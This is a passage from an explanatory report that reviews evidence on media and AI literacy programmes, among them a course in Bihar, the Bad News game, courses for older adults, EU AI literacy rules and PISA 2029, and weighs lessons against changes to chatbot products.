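With an advantage of 0.26, the average student from a course village would outscore about 60% of the comparison group. The result for politics is the most striking, because the course had avoided the subject and the test used new claims from India's 2024 election. Students seem to have learned how to judge claims, not just a list of health facts. Yet they were no better than the comparison group at explaining ideas from the course, such as confirmation bias, so a written exam on the material might have missed the benefit.

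Greater suspicion of all claims could explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose students accept 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If they became more suspicious of everything and accepted only 38% of the false claims, they would still accept about 91% of the true ones. The difference between the two rates would grow from 45 to 53 percentage points with no change in their ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′). Students in Bihar did become slightly more doubtful of true health claims at first. Four months later, however, their belief in false health claims was 0.33 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, while their belief in true ones was only 0.06 lower, which could be due to chance. The pattern for political claims was similar (0.31 and 0.01).

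Better teaching might explain part of the gains. A media literacy organisation chose 50 teachers for the course from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers separately. An ordinary school might not get the same results with its existing staff.

### Who benefited in Bihar?

Amar and colleagues found that the benefit to participating students did not differ consistently by family wealth, caste, religion, age or knowledge of science, so the course raised the average without visibly widening these gaps. Boys and girls improved equally at judging claims, but only boys became more willing to act against misinformation, for instance by correcting a friend.

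But the course did not reach everyone. Families had to express interest before the researchers assigned villages to the course or to English lessons, and only families with a child in grades 8 to 12 could join. About 42% of pupils in Bihar leave school before grade 10, so many of the teenagers with the least schooling would have missed the course.

The parents' results are encouraging because few of these parents would take such a course. The typical mother had left school by grade 5 and the typical father by grade 9. Students took home summary sheets and did some of their homework with their families, which may be how the lessons spread. But parents clearly improved only at judging health claims, so children may have passed on particular facts rather than a habit of checking.

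Amar and colleagues estimate that the course cost $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing teachers taught it and development costs were excluded. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a follow-up in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy. How to teach adults who have left school remains an open problem.

### Shorter programmes

Most earlier programmes were much shorter. Badrinathan's experiment with 1,224 participants in India, reported in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour of in-person training during the 2019 election. Amar and colleagues compare their course with this programme and several others.

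| Programme | Length | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Tips for Indians who were online | A few minutes | 0.11 |
| Tips given face to face in India | A few minutes | None detected |
| Video of tips in Côte d'Ivoire | Four minutes | 0.12–0.15 |
| Badrinathan's training in India | One hour | None detected |
| Classes in Bihar | Six hours over 14 weeks | 0.32 |

The Indian tips helped English-speaking city dwellers who used the internet, but had no detectable effect on people who received them offline. Help like this may widen the gap between the two groups.

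Longer teaching probably helps, but this comparison cannot prove it, because the programmes also differed in their teachers, audiences and tests. Students in Bihar seemed to benefit only after at least two classes, but those who attended more classes may have been more motivated from the start. Amar and colleagues warn against reading much into this result.

### Do lessons about AI errors last?

Researchers tested people within minutes of most of the lessons in the previous section, and two days after the French school workshop. The only evidence of a longer effect concerns artificial faces. Gray and colleagues mention a training method that greatly improved ordinary people's ability to detect such faces, with an effect that lasted at least 20 days. *When fakes feel real*, published in October 2026, also cites lasting gains from more thorough training, but says that researchers still need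 to extend this work to ageing.

Lessons on spotting visible flaws in AI-generated images stop helping once image generators no longer produce those flaws, even if people remember what they learned. Learning to look up who published a picture should remain useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on the picture having flaws.

### Courses for older adults

Older adults are rarely in school, and many no longer have an employer to train them. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) studied *MediaWise for Seniors*, a stand-alone, one-hour online course that taught older adults to check what other websites say about a claim and to search for the origin of a picture. Between September and December 2020, 143 people with an average age of 67 judged six headlines before taking the course and six afterwards. A comparison group of 238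 older adults judged the same headlines without taking the course.

| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course, all headlines | 64% | 85% |
| Course, true headlines | 52% | 88% |
| Course, false headlines | 75% | 82% |
| Comparison group, all headlines | 55% | 57% |

Most of the participants' gain was on true headlines, so they clearly did more than become suspicious. By a rough calculation, their d′ rose from 0.7 to 2.1. They said they had looked up 71% of the headlines after the course, compared with 4% before it. This would have worked well because the fact-checking site Snopes had covered all the headlines, but it would help less with a new AI-made claim that nobody has checked.

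Moore and Hancock studied people who had volunteered for the course, and did not assign them to it at random. They analysed only those who had finished the course and both surveys, and don't report how many dropped out. The second survey came straight after the course, so it cannot show whether people kept following the advice to look things up.

The study also shows how a voluntary course can widen a gap among older people. Those who signed up were already 9 percentage points more accurate than the comparison group before the course, and 28 points more accurate afterwards. Only 80 of the 238 people in the comparison group said they would be interested in taking it. The benefit was similar when Moore and Hancock compared participants with just these 80, which makes motivation a less likely explanation for the gain. But the study doesn't show whether the course would help the other two thirds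 of the comparison group, or how to get them to take it.

Other programmes make more effort to reach people. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* describes one in Singapore that taught digital skills at home to low-income people aged 55 and over, typically for three months. The study had 138 participants. *Impact of a culturally adapted digital literacy intervention on older people* covers 56 people aged 60 and over recruited at community centres, 32 of whom received five face-to-face sessions and three months of remote support. Both studies reported changes in general digital literacy, which includes using a phone or the internet but is different from noticing that a chatbot's answer is wrong.

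### The same game in several countries

Inoculation means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing later. In the game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes running a fake news site and learn six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and stirring up anger. *Prebunking interventions based on "inoculation" theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren, 2020) tested German, Greek and Polish versions of the game between March and October 2019. Players rated the reliability of six fake Twitter posts from 1 to 7, before and after playing.

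| | Players | Before | After | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,038 | 2.59 | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| Greece | 1,518 | 2.36 | 1.99 | 0.36 |
| Poland | 1,332 | 2.52 | 2.14 | 0.33 |

The effect size d measures the change in standard deviations. The effects look about as large as the one in Bihar, but they are much weaker evidence of better judgment. There was no comparison group, and players rated the same posts twice. All six posts were fake, so players may just have become more suspicious, as the pooled re-analysis found in most of the game's experiments.

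An earlier Swedish version included three genuine posts, and players rated these no lower after the game. But one was about President Trump wanting to build a wall on the Mexican border. Most players probably knew that already, so even very suspicious ones would have had little reason to doubt it.

The similar results in the three countries may also reflect who chose to play. Players tended to be younger, more educated, more liberal and more often male than the general population. The game might work equally well on such people in Germany and Poland, yet not work on everyone in either country. Players' gains were slightly smaller at older ages, perhaps because the designers wrote the game for people aged 15 to 35. In Poland, conservatives gained slightly more than liberals, but they had trusted the fake posts more at the start, so they had more room to improve.

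Some of the added doubt that researchers measure just after a lesson may fade, while the useful part remains. In research by Basol and colleagues that Moore and Hancock cite, an inoculation lesson first made people more sceptical of both true and false news. A week later they were still more sceptical of false news, but no longer of true news. The students in Bihar showed a similar pattern over four months.

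In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied short videos about three manipulation tactics, including scapegoating and taking facts out of context. They surveyed 19,735 people, partly to learn whether such videos work for people aged 45 and over. The videos came from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. YouTube videos can reach people who would never look for a game about fake news, though we cannot tell from the number of viewers how many judged claims better afterwards.

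### Why most trials cannot show who gains

Comparing how much two groups gain takes far more participants than measuring the average gain. If a lesson raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations on average, a trial needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If graduates gain 0.15 standard deviations more than other people, the trial needs about 5,600 people to have the same chance of detecting that difference, even if half the participants are graduates.

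If the difference in gains between two groups is half as large as the average gain, a trial needs 16 times as many participants to detect it as to detect the average gain. Each group contains only half of the participants, so its gain is harder to measure, and subtracting one uncertain gain from another adds further uncertainty. Together these double the margin of error. Because the difference is also half as large as the average gain, the trial has to be four times as precise. Precision grows with the square root of the number of participants, so this takes 16 times as many people.

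A group that makes up a small part of the sample is harder still to study. If people over 65 were a tenth of the participants, detecting the same difference would take about 15,500 people. The trial in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* had 184, enough to reliably detect only an average gain of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or a difference in gain of at least about 0.8 between two groups of equal size.

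A small trial that finds no difference by age or education is weak evidence that there is none. Roozenbeek and colleagues chose not to report in detail whether the game's effect varied with age or schooling, partly because such tests often have too few participants. The first survey in Bihar was large enough to be informative. But by a rough calculation, the four-month survey could have missed a difference of almost 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is as large as the whole effect. It is therefore uncertain whether the benefit lasted equally well for richer and poorer students.

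### The AI literacy duty in Europe

The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Since then, Article 4 has required companies that provide or use AI systems only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU says in the amending regulation that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every company and created extra work, particularly for small ones.

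The duty covers employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, such as contractors, and it applies even to ordinary chatbots. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, companies don't have to use standard training or obtain certificates. The regulator recommends that they record what they taught, for how long and to whom, and that they evaluate their measures regularly. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

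These records could show how many employees were trained, but not whether they now accept fewer wrong answers. A company could comply by giving a lesson like the one in Estonia, after which pupils rejected more of ChatGPT's correct solutions. The duty also does nothing for pensioners, unemployed people or a tenant at home who asks a chatbot about a notice period.

### What PISA 2029 will test

In 2029, the OECD's PISA school tests will include one on media and AI literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what it will cover. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped create *Bad News*, is one of the experts who wrote the draft.

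The draft would give a quarter of the time to analysing and evaluating content, a quarter to creating it, and the rest to using digital tools, working with others and acting responsibly. In one sample task, students decide whether images are AI-generated and explain why. In others, they compare sources to check a claim or decide when to use a chatbot. Some longer tasks would take place in a simulated online environment with a web browser, where students choose what to look up.

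This would be much better than surveys that ask people how well they understand AI. It could also show how large the gaps are between students from different countries and backgrounds. The image task will measure how well students tell real pictures from AI-generated ones only if the scoring also counts the real pictures they wrongly call AI-generated.

The PISA test will not show whether lessons work. Students will report what they learned about media and AI at school, but schools that teach these subjects may differ from others in many other ways. A single test also cannot show whether a student's skills last. PISA tests only 15-year-olds in school, so it will miss teenagers who have dropped out and all adults, including the older people who do worst with AI portraits.

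### Lessons or changes to products?

A company can change its product for everybody at once, including people who would never take a course. Suppose each user of a chatbot sees 100 wrong answers a year and accepts 50 of them. If a good lesson reduces this to 30 but only 5% of users take it, it prevents an average of one mistake per user. A default warning that reduces the number from 50 to 47 for everyone prevents three, although the lesson is far better for those who take it.

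Default warnings can also make people doubt correct answers. If each user also receives 1,900 right answers a year, and the warning makes people reject an additional 1% of them, each user loses 19 right answers to avoid three wrong ones. The short warning about persuasive chatbots may do similar harm if it also makes people resist good arguments.

Warnings may not undo the influence of a fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports experiments in which people judged whether a man was guilty of a crime, and fake videos still influenced people who had been warned. The third experiment provides little evidence about older adults because its participants were aged 19 to 58, with an average age of about 31.

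Changing how a chatbot presents its answers may work better than a general warning. In Yazan and colleagues' web search experiment, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the chatbot used a neutral tone instead of a warm one. In the pooled American experiments, showing the publisher next to a headline was also associated with better discernment. Neither change requires users to remember a lesson, but people who already know which publishers are reliable will benefit more from seeing their names.

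Product changes have weaknesses that lessons don't. A company can remove a warning at any time, and the warning no longer protects users who switch to another chatbot. Built-in checking tools might also leave people worse at judging content on their own, and there was some sign of this in the month-long chatbot study. The students in Bihar, by contrast, could apply what they had learned to political claims they hadn't seen in class.
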